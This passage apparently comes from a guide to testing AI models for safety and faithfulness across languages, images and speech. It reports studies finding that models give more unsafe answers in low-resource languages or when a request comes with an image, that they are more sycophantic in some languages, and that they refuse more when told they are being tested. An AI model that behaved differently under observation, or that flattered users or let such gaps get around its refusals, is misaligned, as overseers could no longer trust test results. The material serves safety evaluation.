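A model that gives an unsafe answer in Swahili may also give one to the same prompt in English. To find out how many unsafe answers the change of language adds, a tester can leave out the prompts the model already failed in English.

| | Unsafe in X | Safe in X | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in English | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe in English | 220 | 680 | 900 |
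| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The unsafe rate is 10 per cent in English and 30 per cent in X, a raw gap of 20 percentage points. Of the 900 prompts with a safe English answer, 220 got an unsafe answer in X, so the conditioned rate is

$$\frac{220}{900} = 24.4\%.$$

The conditioned rate is higher partly because it excludes the 20 prompts that were unsafe in English and safe in X. It is useful for measuring how often an English test is falsely reassuring, while the raw gap is better for comparing the two languages overall.

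*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) tested ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages. When the English answer was safe, the translated prompt got an unsafe answer in 21.9 to 44.4 per cent of cases on average, depending on the model. The risk was concentrated in certain language families, which were broadly the same across models.

That agreement is hard to interpret because the riskier languages also tended to have more degenerate translations (ones that had broken down, for instance into repeated words). The order of the languages could therefore partly reflect where the translation failed. But Migone also found that the order varied significantly between models, and this variation remained under every control in the study. Bad translations alone can't easily explain why one model does worse than another in a particular language.

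The measure was even less reliable for ranking models. Migone calculated it from the same set of answers under three conditioning schemes meant to estimate the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed rank.

An invented example shows how the choice of prompts can change a ranking. Suppose model A answers 900 prompts safely in English and fails 220 of those in language X, while model B answers only 600 safely in English and fails 132 of those in X. If each model is tested only on the prompts it answered safely in English, A looks worse, with a failure rate of 24.4 per cent to B's 22.0. But A's 900 prompts include many difficult ones that B already failed in English. On the 550 prompts that both models answered safely in English, B might look worse, failing 115 (20.9 per cent) to A's 82 (14.9 per cent).

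Chance also affects a conditioned rate. If a model gave unsafe answers to a random 10 per cent of prompts in every language, its conditioned rate would be 10 per cent even though language made no difference. To measure the effect of chance, the tester can run the English prompts a second time and calculate what share of the prompts answered safely the first time get unsafe answers the second time. If 6 per cent do, only the part of the Swahili rate above 6 per cent needs another explanation.

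Welo Data (2026) announced the study, which covers 210,000 pairs of a model and a prompt, as its own research in January. The company sells multilingual training data for AI, so it benefits if developers believe their models need more of it. That doesn't make the results wrong, but it makes independent replication more valuable.

### Harms that translated prompts miss

Translated prompts can only test for harms that were in the original test. South Korea has a rental system called *jeonse*, in which tenants pay landlords a large lump-sum deposit. Fraud involving these deposits is a serious problem there, but a translated American test would not include a prompt about it. For XL-SafetyBench, Choi and colleagues used 25 types of harm that apply everywhere and another 25 specific to each country. They used language models with web search to generate candidates for the local types, and two native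 speakers per country chose among them.

On average, the ten leading models gave unsafe answers to 34.5 per cent of the American prompts, 52.8 per cent of the Korean ones and 57.0 per cent of those for the United Arab Emirates. The gap was wide even for some fairly safe models. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, gave unsafe answers to 4.0 per cent of the American prompts and 21.1 per cent of the Emirati ones.

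These rates can't separate the effect of the language from that of the country's subject matter, because each country has one language and its own prompts. The prompts may also differ in difficulty. A program rewrote each one until other models gave an unsafe answer, and those models may have given unsafe answers more readily in some languages.

Some local harms call for a warning rather than a refusal. For example, throwing bread away is disrespectful in Türkiye, and a good assistant would point this out to a visitor planning to do it. Choi and colleagues tested whether models notice such problems. The leading models did so 83.2 per cent of the time when the user asked directly about the plan, but 49.9 per cent of the time when the same detail appeared within a larger task, such as planning an event. Testing with direct questions can therefore greatly overstate how well a model will protect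 users from such mistakes.

Giving a prompt a local setting can make responses more or less safe, depending on the model. As described earlier, *ROK-FORTRESS* found that Korean settings made models safer on average. *How I Aligned Your Model* compared translated and localised versions of harmful requests in several languages. In the eight languages it shows as examples, localisation raised Apertus-8B's unsafe rate in all eight but lowered the other three models' rates in most. Testers therefore need both translated and localised versions.

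Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked at what happens inside models instead of at their answers. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful questions in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi, then rewrote them to sound natural locally. The researchers recorded the internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads a prompt. They averaged these for harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for safe ones. The result, $r_{\text{en}}$, is a direction in the model's internal space that separates the two groups and that earlier work links to refusal. They calculated the same difference for each African language, $r_{\ell}$, and measured how much of the English direction it retained:

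$$\text{retained share} = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\ell}}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}} \times 100\%.$$

A share of 100 per cent means that harmful prompts move the model as far along this direction as they do in English. Zero means no movement along it, and a negative share means movement in the opposite direction. Each cell gives the share for literal prompts first, then for localised ones.

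| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% / 1.9% | −7.4% / −7.6% | −1.2% / 0.5% |
| Hausa | −0.6% / −2.9% | −1.6% / −3.7% | 1.0% / −2.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4% / −7.7% | 27.3% / 27.7% | −1.1% / −2.3% |
| Twi | 3.7% / 2.4% | 5.8% / 4.9% | 8.6% / 6.6% |

Localised prompts retained less of the signal than literal translations in 10 of the 12 cases, but the difference was never much more than three percentage points. Translating the English prompts literally had already removed nearly all of the signal. For these small models, the language seems to matter far more than the local setting.

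However, a weak signal doesn't prove that a model would give a harmful answer. A model with 7 or 8 billion parameters may not understand Twi well enough to tell a harmful question from a safe one, and its answer might then be useless rather than dangerous.

Another approach is to ask local people to write the tests. tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* describes a public benchmark from July 2026. The organisers selected 4,216 tests from more than 42,000 attempts to make a model misbehave. A third are in Swahili and the rest are in seven other languages, including Hausa, Yoruba and Amharic. The published material gives no results for any model.

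### An audit of chatbots in Persian

The Anti-Defamation League, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok in English and Persian in March 2026, during the war in Iran. According to Israel National News, all four rejected antisemitic claims less effectively in Persian. Persian answers more often hedged or partly accepted a false premise. For example, when a question included a derogatory Persian term about Jews, the answers rarely mentioned antisemitism and treated the question as an ordinary one about politics.

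Tests that count refusals or dangerous instructions would miss the kind of harm this audit covers, because a user who asks whether a conspiracy theory is true should get a clear answer. An English test would also probably not include the Persian term.

The audit collected 800 answers to only eight prompts, which is 12 or 13 answers for each combination of prompt, chatbot and language. That is enough to show a large, consistent difference on one prompt. The answers are weak evidence of how the chatbots would handle other questions about Jews or the war, because another eight prompts might give different results. The ADL, an advocacy body, also chose the prompts and decided what counted as a good answer, so it would be useful for Persian-speaking raters from outside the organisation to score the same answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them.

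The differences may have more than one cause. ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links in its English answers and none in Persian. Gemini's English answers cited the war, while its Persian answers discussed a hypothetical conflict. The chatbots may have searched the web less often in Persian, in which case better safety training wouldn't fix those answers. Turning off web search in both languages would help show how much of the gap remains without it.

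### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* tested it in 38 languages with six models of 7 to 24 billion parameters. The test, described earlier, forces a choice between two prewritten answers, one that agrees with the user and one that disagrees or refuses. The model counts as sycophantic if it assigns a higher average probability per token to the answer that agrees.

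All six models were more sycophantic in the five languages that the paper calls "zero-shot", including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in high-resource languages. The gap ranged from 11.1 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to 36.4 for Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages. In the paper's low-resource group, which includes Hindi, Tamil and Urdu, Sarvam-M was about as sycophantic as in high-resource languages. This suggests that training for particular languages can help in those languages, but not in languages the training left out.

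The models were no safer on dangerous topics than on neutral ones. Qwen 2.5 7B's gap between high-resource and zero-shot languages was 18.2 points on neutral topics, such as technology, and 19.8 points on dangerous topics, such as illegal activities. On dangerous topics in zero-shot languages, several models preferred the agreeing answer more than 70 per cent of the time.

The forced choice avoids garbled answers, but the model may still not understand the question. A model that understood nothing might choose at random, giving a sycophancy rate of about 50 per cent. If its rate in English is 30 per cent, this would look like a 20-point rise in sycophancy. Random choice wouldn't explain rates above 70 per cent. Those could reflect real sycophancy, or they could arise because agreeing answers repeat more of the user's words, which a model with a poor grasp of Khmer may still find easy to predict.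 A tester could check this by adding agreeing and disagreeing answers about harmless facts, with the same amount of repetition.

The paper links sycophancy to how many tokens a model needs for each word, and suggests that safety training transfers poorly when words are split into many pieces. But it uses spaces to count words, and Khmer, Lao and Burmese aren't normally written with a space after every word. The measure therefore exaggerates splitting in some of the languages with the highest sycophancy rates. Words also tend to be split more in languages with little training data, so the correlation can't separate the effect of splitting from the effect of having little data.

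### Telling the model that it is being tested

Test results are only useful if models behave the same way with ordinary users. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, checked this in English and five Indian languages: Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. They gave four open models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in each language. Every request began with a sentence telling the model that it was a helpful assistant, and in four of the five conditions the researchers added a note in the language of the request. Compared with no note, refusals rose by these amounts, in percentage points:

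| Content of the note | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Answers are logged to improve the service | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| A safety team reviews the logged answers | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| This is a safety test, stated in a machine-style tag | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| This is a safety test, stated plainly | +13.8 | +3.9 |

The plain statement increased refusals of harmful requests by 14.4 points in the Indian languages and 10.6 in English, which brought the two rates level. Without it, the models refused less often in the Indian languages. Telling models that they are being tested could therefore hide a gap between languages that real users would encounter.

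It also made the models less helpful. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 6.9 to 11.3 per cent in the Indian languages, but by only 1.1 percentage points in English.

The models learned of the test from the notes, so the study doesn't show that they recognise one on their own. A model may also treat such a note as an instruction to be careful. Comparing the two kinds of logging was meant to isolate the effect of evaluation, but the safety-team note also mentions compliance with usage policies, which reminds the model that there are rules. The models ran without extended reasoning and had 24 to 72 billion parameters, so larger models may react differently.

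The labels are also somewhat uncertain. In Telugu, kappa between the judge and a native speaker was only 0.56, compared with at least 0.85 in the other Indian languages, though most of the disagreements came from four prompts. Native speakers checked only a small sample of the translated prompts.

Testers should make prompts look like ordinary messages and keep words such as "evaluation" out of the system prompt. They can also run some prompts with and without a note like these to see how much the framing changes the results in each language.

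### Why safety training may not carry over

Shen and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on safety examples they had translated into high- and low-resource languages. The table shows the share of the model's relevant answers that were harmful before and after this training, and the same share for Meta's own chat version of the model.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
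|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| Trained on examples of good answers | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| Trained on comparisons between answers | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

Before safety training, the gap in harmful answers between high-resource and low-resource languages was only three points. It grew to 21 points in Meta's version because safety training reduced harmful answers much more in high-resource languages. Shen and colleagues expected safety examples in the low-resource languages to help, but found little improvement. They conclude that the bottleneck is pretraining, because a model that has seen very little Igbo can't learn much from safety examples in Igbo.

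Poor translation could also explain the results. A fairly small translation model produced the safety examples, and training on poor Kamba examples may do little to make a model safer, even if the model handles Kamba well. Human translations of a few thousand examples would help separate the effect of translation quality from that of the model's ability in the language. The experiment also used only one small model, from 2023.

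Later work suggests that models do share some safety mechanisms between languages. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) traced internal pathways involved in safe behaviour. Models were safer in languages that shared more of these pathways with high-resource languages, and became less safe in those languages when the researchers blocked the pathways. The blocking experiment makes this stronger evidence than a correlation alone.

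*SEDATE* (2026) reduced unsafe answers in all seven languages it tested by changing the activity of a shared set of neurons. The largest drop it highlights for an instruction-tuned model was 40 points, for Mistral in English. But it measured safety with Llama Guard 3, a classifier that flags unsafe text, and the flagged rate could also have fallen because more answers were incoherent.

These findings don't necessarily contradict the very weak signals that Oppong and colleagues found in Amharic, Hausa and Twi. Sharing may be strong between well-resourced languages and weaker in languages with little training data. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) fits this view, as it found that English-only training did not ensure safety in other languages and that safety carried over better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. A good safety result in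 Spanish is therefore some evidence of safety in Portuguese, but very little evidence of safety in Hausa.

In some cases, a model seems to have learned to refuse unsafe requests but fails to do so in another language. *All Languages Matter* found that asking ChatGPT to think in English before answering in the user's language reduced unsafe answers in languages other than English by 42 per cent. This can work only if the model understands the request, so failure to apply learned refusals probably explains safety gaps in Russian or French better than those in Kamba.

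The unsafe rate alone can't separate these explanations. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to the usual success rate, which combines several causes of failure in one number. A tester can start to separate them by asking a native speaker whether each Swahili prompt that got an unsafe answer still means the same as the English original. In a new conversation, the tester can then ask the model to explain the Swahili request in English. If the Swahili prompt has kept its meaning, and the model explains it correctly but refuses the English version, poor transfer of safety training becomes the most likely explanation. If the model explains the request incorrectly, its poor Swahili is at least part of the problem.

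## Testing faithfulness and helpfulness with images and speech

The patient with the medicine leaflet may photograph the page or ask her question aloud instead of typing. The model must first recognize the words in the image or audio, which adds new sources of error.

### How images and speech reach a model

Some systems convert images and speech to text first. Software extracts the words in a photograph, or a speech recogniser transcribes what the user said, and an ordinary language model responds to the text. Engineers call the speech version a cascade.

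Other systems use an encoder, a network that converts an image or a recording into units that the language model can process alongside text. Developers train the encoder and the language model to work together, so the model doesn't need a transcript.

A cascade fails when the transcript is wrong or incomplete. In an example from *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026), the recogniser transcribed the word "mountie" in a question as "Amante", which removed the clue that the answer was a Canadian city. A transcript also leaves out tone of voice. In *Do Spoken Language Models Hear Speech as They Read Text?* (2026), a version of the model given typed text did well on tasks that depend on wording but worse on tasks that depend on how something sounds.

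An encoder can keep the tone but lose the exact words. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) describes a speech model that recognized a request for music but replaced "rap" with "rock". A similar error in the name of a medicine could be dangerous.

The two kinds of system can also behave almost identically. Billa compared Ultravox, a speech model with an encoder, to a cascade built on the same language model. When both put a news story in the wrong category, they chose the same wrong category 96 per cent of the time. In 81 per cent of these shared errors the transcription was correct, so the errors came from the language model and better audio processing would not have prevented them.

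### The same question in three forms

To measure how much an input type lowers the score, the tester gives the same model each question as typed text, as text inside an image and as speech. The instructions, the scoring and the amount of reasoning allowed have to be the same for all three.

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, compared typed text with text in images for seven models. One of their tests was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Four of the models had these accuracies, in per cent:

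| Model | All typed | Problem in image, instruction typed | All in image | Model copies out the text, then answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 85.1 | 96.5 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 39.6 | 30.7 | 94.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1 | 4.5 | 94.9 | 96.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 49.5 | 42.5 | 87.9 |

Qwen3-VL-8B lost 63 points when the whole problem was in an image but regained them all when it copied out the text first, so it could evidently read the image. After analysing more than 4,000 errors, Sun and colleagues concluded that images mainly make models reason less. Answers to image questions were 5 to 19 times shorter than answers to text questions and skipped the working. A tester should therefore compare answer lengths before attributing errors to poor image quality.

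Some low scores look like faults in the test. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 94.9 per cent with everything in the image but 4.5 per cent when the instruction was typed, even though it then had less text to read from the image. The low score seems more likely to come from a problem with the format of its answers than from an inability to read. Copying out the text isn't a neutral check either, since it lowered GPT-5.2's score by 28 points.

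The appearance of the text also matters. Changing the font changed accuracy by up to 47 points, and handwriting lowered it most. Most models did better with page images from real scientific papers than with typed text, and GPT-5.2 rose from 52 to 77 per cent. But on questions about Wikipedia articles, which are closer to the leaflet test, GPT-5.2 fell from 97.5 per cent with typed text to 85.5 per cent with a screenshot, and to 71.7 per cent when the instructions were in the image too. To find out what patients will experience, it is better to photograph real leaflets, because words on a plain white background may give a different result.

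A control can show whether extra input alone lowers accuracy. *TokenSwap* (2026) replaced words in questions with pictures of the things they named, and accuracy fell by 13.5 points with one picture and by about 20 with more. When it kept the words and added blank images, accuracy stayed within one point of the text-only score, so the longer input did not cause the drop.

When some of a question's meaning exists only in the sound or the picture, typed text can't match it exactly and isn't a fair baseline. *TRIAD* (2026) uses questions that are ambiguous without the sound or the picture. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89.2 to 83.6 per cent when the researchers replaced the audio with a transcript and notes on the tone of voice, and to 79.8 per cent when they also replaced the image with a description.

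*XModBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 10,220 multiple-choice questions that use text, images and audio variously as clues and answer options. With written answer options, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88.6 per cent when the clue was visual and 71.0 per cent when it was audio. People scored 95.6 and 92.4 per cent. The audio includes barking dogs, music and passing vehicles, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model understands a spoken question.

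The tester should also record when a system can't accept the input at all. In *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), this happened with 8 per cent of requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro and 37 per cent to Claude Opus 4.6. A rejected file and a misread one both leave the user without help, but a developer would fix them differently.

### Objects that are not in the picture

A tester can check a description of a photograph claim by claim, as with text, but somebody has to look at every picture. POPE, a 2023 test, instead uses yes/no questions about single objects, such as "Is there a bottle in the image?" *Generate, but Verify* (2025) notes that this makes the assessment more stable.

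A set of yes/no questions should have equal numbers of "yes" and "no" as correct answers. Suppose a tester shows a model photographs of medicine cabinets and asks whether each of 100 objects is there, when 50 are and 50 aren't. Here are three invented models.

| Model | "Yes" to objects present | "Yes" to objects absent | Accuracy | Yes-rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says yes | 50 | 50 | 50% | 100% | 67% |
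| Leans towards yes | 48 | 22 | 76% | 70% | 80% |
| Leans towards no | 28 | 2 | 76% | 30% | 70% |

The yes-rate is the share of questions answered "yes", and it should be close to 50 per cent here. If 90 of the 100 objects were present, the model that always answers "yes" would be 90 per cent accurate without using the images.

The other two models have the same accuracy but make opposite mistakes. One reports 22 objects that aren't there, while the other reports only two but misses nearly half of the real ones. Many studies using POPE report F1, which is higher for the first model because it ignores correct "no" answers. A table should therefore include the share of absent objects that each model said were present, separately for each language, since a model may be more biased towards "yes" in Swahili than in English.

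The choice of absent objects affects how difficult the test is. POPE picks some at random, some because they are common, and some because they often appear alongside the objects in the picture. A model shown a toothbrush may wrongly infer that there is also toothpaste.

Questions about relations, such as whether the bottle is to the left of the box, are harder to write. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) uses computer-generated scenes with a record of every object's properties and position. A program works out the right answer from the record and counts any answer that contradicts it as a hallucination. Even so, an audit flagged 138 of the 600 questions, including 94 of the 150 about relations. Most of the flagged relation questions used a description that fit several objects in the scene, so without the audit, the test would have counted reasonable answers as hallucinations.

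Newer tests edit the image. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) replaced the thing that each question asked about with something else, so the correct answer was always "no". Models still said "yes" in 27 per cent (Qwen3-VL-4B) to 63 per cent (LLaVA-1.5-7B) of cases. The much larger Qwen3-VL-32B said "yes" more often than Qwen3-VL-4B, in 35 per cent of cases. A model that always answered "no" would get a perfect score, so testers also need its answers to the unedited images.

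### Whether the model used the image

A correct answer doesn't prove that the model used the picture, because the answer may be easy to guess. For example, someone who has never seen a photographed medicine leaflet might still guess that the daily limit it gives is three tablets.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the images or videos from six widely used tests and asked the questions unchanged. They divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them:

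$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}.$$

Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy on average. The share was highest on medical tests.

This score does not correct for lucky guesses. If a model gets 80 per cent right with images and 60 per cent without, its mirage score is 75 per cent. With four answer options, random guessing would get 25 per cent right, so the model keeps (60 − 25) ÷ (80 − 25), or 64 per cent, of its above-chance accuracy without images. That is lower but still far too high for a test of vision.

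Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the public questions from a chest X-ray test, without the X-rays. By learning patterns in how the questions were written, it outscored the leading image models on held-out questions and beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent. With no image provided, GPT-5.1 scored lower when it was told the image was missing and asked to guess than when the question implied that there was one, so asking a model to guess is not a reliable way to find questions that can be answered without the image.

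Missing images are also a faithfulness problem. When Asadi and colleagues asked about images they had never attached, the leading models confidently described them more than 60 per cent of the time on average. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore get a detailed answer about a leaflet the model never received. A helpful reply would tell her that the photograph is missing, so the leaflet test should include some questions with no photograph attached.

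Offering an "unknown" option may not stop models from guessing. In *Seeing without Looking*, five models almost never chose it when there was no image. Two of them chose it about 80 per cent of the time when heavy noise covered the image, so a model that often chooses "unknown" for a poor image won't necessarily do so when the image is missing.

Swapping the image gives clearer evidence than removing it. The tester can edit a copy of the leaflet so that the limit is two tablets, photograph both versions and ask the same question about each. A model that answers "three" both times isn't reading the number. A matching answer with and without the image is harder to interpret, because the model may have read the number when it had the image and guessed it when it didn't. *Mirage Probes* (2026) treats such a match only as a proxy for ignoring the image.

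Answer options can give away the answer too. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) introduces a Polish test and includes one run without the image and another without the question. In the second run, the model gets only the image and the options, so a high score means the options are too revealing.

### Spoken questions

VoiceBench (2024) was one of the first broad tests of voice assistants. According to *DiffuPlex* (2026), it has 7,783 examples from nine tasks, including 345 of the checkable instructions from IFEval. It covers knowledge, instruction-following and safety, but *Which Evaluation for Which Model?* (2025) lists it as English only.

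Later tests found much larger differences between text and voice. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) rewrote 2,931 questions from text tests to sound natural aloud. On competition mathematics, GPT-5 answered 74.8 per cent of the typed questions correctly, while GPT-realtime, OpenAI's voice model, answered 6.1 per cent of the spoken ones. On factual questions, GPT-5 scored 48.3 per cent and GPT-realtime 27.4 per cent.

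These gaps reflect more than the effect of speech, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-5 and GPT-realtime are different models, and GPT-realtime has to start talking almost at once, while GPT-5 can work through a problem first. Typing the same questions to GPT-realtime would give a matched comparison, but Lin and colleagues decided against it because a voice model is built for fast replies even when the question is typed. Its typed score would therefore mix the effect of the input type with the effect of having to answer quickly.

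In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) tested voice assistants on 278 customer service tasks, such as exchanging an order or changing a flight. They checked the result in the company's database, so a polite conversation that left the order unchanged counted as a failure. GPT-5 completed 85 per cent of the tasks by text. Voice systems from OpenAI, Google and xAI completed 31 to 51 per cent with clear American speech, and 26 to 38 per cent with varied accents, background noise and interruptions.

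Accents generally reduced performance the most. They reduced the performance of xAI's system by 38 per cent compared with clear speech, but had almost no effect on Google's. Across all the tasks, xAI's system lost only about a quarter of its performance when accents, noise and interruptions were combined, so the 38 per cent figure may come from a subset of the tasks. The callers were simulated, which may explain some of the failures. In a review of 91 failures, 79 to 90 per cent were attributed to the assistant, and some of the rest may be faults in the simulation.

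*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) tests assistants with hesitant, natural speech. One system can be more accurate than another and still complete fewer tasks, because it sometimes doesn't reply. The last column below is the first column divided by the second, assuming that a request with no reply counts as a failure.

| System | Tasks completed | Requests that got a reply | Tasks completed when it replied |
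|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 60% | 96% | 63% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54% | 78% | 69% |
| Cascade | 45% | 100% | 45% |

Gemini Live's main problem here is failing to reply. The cascade always replies, but it gets more tasks wrong and takes about ten seconds to respond, compared with about four for Gemini Live.

Background noise can change which system performs better. Billa had models judge whether spoken film reviews were positive. In quiet conditions, Gemini 2.0 Flash was 2.0 points ahead of a cascade of the speech recogniser Whisper and the language model Qwen 2.5 7B. When background chatter was as loud as the speaker, Gemini was 5.6 points behind.

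*Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) found the opposite for spoken questions in Korean. A model that took audio directly beat a cascade at every noise level, and its lead was largest in the worst noise. The two systems used nearly the same language model, so the difference probably comes from how they handle sound.

The studies used different speech models, so neither shows which design handles noise better. The tasks may explain part of the disagreement. A positive film review usually still reads as positive if the recogniser misses a few words, but one wrong name can make a factual question unanswerable. Whisper may also be weaker in Korean than in English. A tester can't assume that the most robust system in English will be the most robust in Swahili.

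Accents complicate English tests as well. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) tested the recognition of African-accented English. The performance of commercial systems varied considerably by country and subject. Language models that accept audio did better with accents but poorly with specialised names, which in a medical setting would include drug names.

To measure how much transcription errors reduce accuracy, the tester can give the same language model the typed questions and the recogniser's transcripts of the spoken ones. If accuracy is 90 per cent with the typed questions and 78 per cent with the transcripts, transcription accounts for the 12-point loss. *ESCUCHA* (2026), a Spanish test, compares speech models with a cascade (a recogniser followed by a language model) and with models that receive only text. If a model does well without the recording, the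 questions don't really test listening.

### Pictures and speech in other languages

Many multilingual image tests translate the questions but keep the original pictures. *CLAIM* (2025) translates POPE's questions with Google Translate and corrects the translations. *VEPO* (2026) also uses translated POPE questions with the original image collections, which mostly show Western scenes. In *Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model scored 75.1 per cent on such questions in English and between 71.8 and 72.9 per cent in German, Spanish, French and Italian.

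The test uses the same pictures for every language, so this small gap must come from the language or the translation. But the test can't show whether a model would recognise *ugali*, a maize dish common in Tanzania, in a photograph.

CVQA uses local pictures and questions written by people who know the culture. It has about 10,400 questions in 31 languages, according to *HinTel-AlignBench* (2025), which reports large gaps for low-resource languages. *IndicVisionBench* (2025) covers English and ten Indian languages, with 5,000 images on cultural topics. *Many Dialects, Many Languages, One Cultural Lens* (2026) adds dialects, pairing 1,152 pictures from Bengali culture with text in four languages and five Bangla dialects.

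*Kaleidoscope* (2025) collects real questions in 18 languages from exams ranging from school mathematics to driving tests. The questions didn't need translating, but the exams differ between countries, so a low score in Nepali may partly reflect a harder exam.

Local pictures can also be used to test models for hallucination. *Once Correct, Still Wrong* (2026) has models judge whether statements about pictures from the Middle East and North Africa are true or false. Because the models judge each statement separately, the test can catch a model that accepts both a correct description of a picture and a false one.

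When both the language and the picture change, however, a low score could come from either. Tonja, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Afri-MCQA*, avoided this by asking about each local picture in both English and an African language. Native speakers in 12 countries wrote about 7,500 questions covering 15 languages and recorded them aloud. The averages for typed multiple-choice questions were:

| Model | English | African languages | Gap |
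|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.7% | 76.3% | 2.4 points |
| Gemma 3n 4B | 55.2% | 41.5% | 13.7 points |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni 7B | 49.8% | 31.3% | 18.5 points |

Gemini's small gap shows that it could interpret most of the questions in both languages. But without answer options, its score in English fell to 38 per cent. Picking a dish's name from four options is much easier than producing it, and users don't usually supply options.

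Tonja and colleagues also ran text tests that need little local knowledge. The gaps between the models' scores in English and African languages were larger on these tests, and they conclude that language is the main limitation. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because guessing gives 25 per cent on the picture questions and Qwen 2.5 Omni 7B scored only 25 points above that in English. It therefore had less room to fall than on the text tests, where it scored 74 and 81 per cent in English.

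Scores close to guessing can also hide a problem with speech. Switching from typed to spoken multiple-choice questions lowered the Qwen models' scores by only one or two points, but in the African languages those scores were already close to guessing. Without options, the small models answered 2 to 5 per cent of the spoken African-language questions correctly. The Qwen models correctly identified which of the 15 languages a recording was in 2 to 4 per cent of the time. If they didn't understand the questions, they could hardly have shown any knowledge of local dishes. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well with speech as with text.

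*VoiceAgentBench* (2025) includes spoken requests in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu and Malayalam, but all its voices are synthetic, which makes the test less realistic. *Multilingual and Multimodal LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes OASIS, for which native speakers of Arabic varieties from 18 countries recorded questions that include dialect and mixed language. Each question can be typed or spoken, with or without a picture, so testers can compare input types within a dialect.

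For the leaflet test, the tester needs at least four scores to find out whether speech is a particular problem in Swahili. Suppose the model answers 90 per cent of the English questions correctly when they are typed and 84 per cent when they are spoken, while in Swahili it answers 70 per cent correctly when typed and 40 per cent when spoken. The score drops by 6 points with speech in English and by 30 in Swahili. Comparing only the two spoken scores would show a 44-point gap between the languages, but 20 points of that gap are also present when the questions are typed.

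## Testing safety with images, speech and video

A user who wants help poisoning a relative can type the request, photograph a written copy or say it aloud, and a safe model should refuse all three. A user can also use images and sound to make a dangerous request from parts that are each harmless on their own.

### Where the harm is

A model may handle one kind of harmful input well and another badly, so testers should sort test items by where the harm is.

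| Harm | Text | Image | What the model has to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the text | harmful | adds emphasis or nothing | the text |
| In the image | neutral, such as a request to describe the picture | a harmful scene or harmful words | the image |
| In the combination | harmless alone | harmless alone | both, and how they relate |

A question and a photograph can each be harmless alone but dangerous together, as when a user asks "Should I drink this?" and attaches a photograph of a bottle of bleach. Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) point out in *MSTS* that most earlier image tests used text that was already unsafe, so a model could refuse without looking at the picture. Testers can check for this by sending the text alone. If the model refuses, the item does little to test whether the model would notice danger in a photograph.

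### The same request with and without an image

In *MMALIGNER*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often six models refused the harmful requests among 972 from MM-SafetyBench. Each request exists both as typed text and as text with an image.

| Model | Typed | With an image | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 41.6% | 0.6% | 40.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 30.4% | 4.0% | 26.3 |
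| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 82.0% | 49.8% | 32.2 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 76.2% | 49.3% | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.0% | 57.0% | 26.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.0% | 46.9% | 22.1 |

The paper reports an average drop in refusals of "31.61%" for the four open models. This is the mean of the four differences, so the unit is percentage points. Average refusals fell from 57.5 to 25.9 per cent, a relative drop of more than half.

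The comparison is fair only if both versions ask for the same thing. Zhang, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash compare the two versions of each request, and these models judged the intent to be the same in 97 and 98 per cent of the harmful pairs. GPT-5.4-mini also classified answers from the open models that were not refusals. On average, 92 per cent of these answers addressed the harmful request at least partly, so most of the drop doesn't seem to come from models misunderstanding the request.

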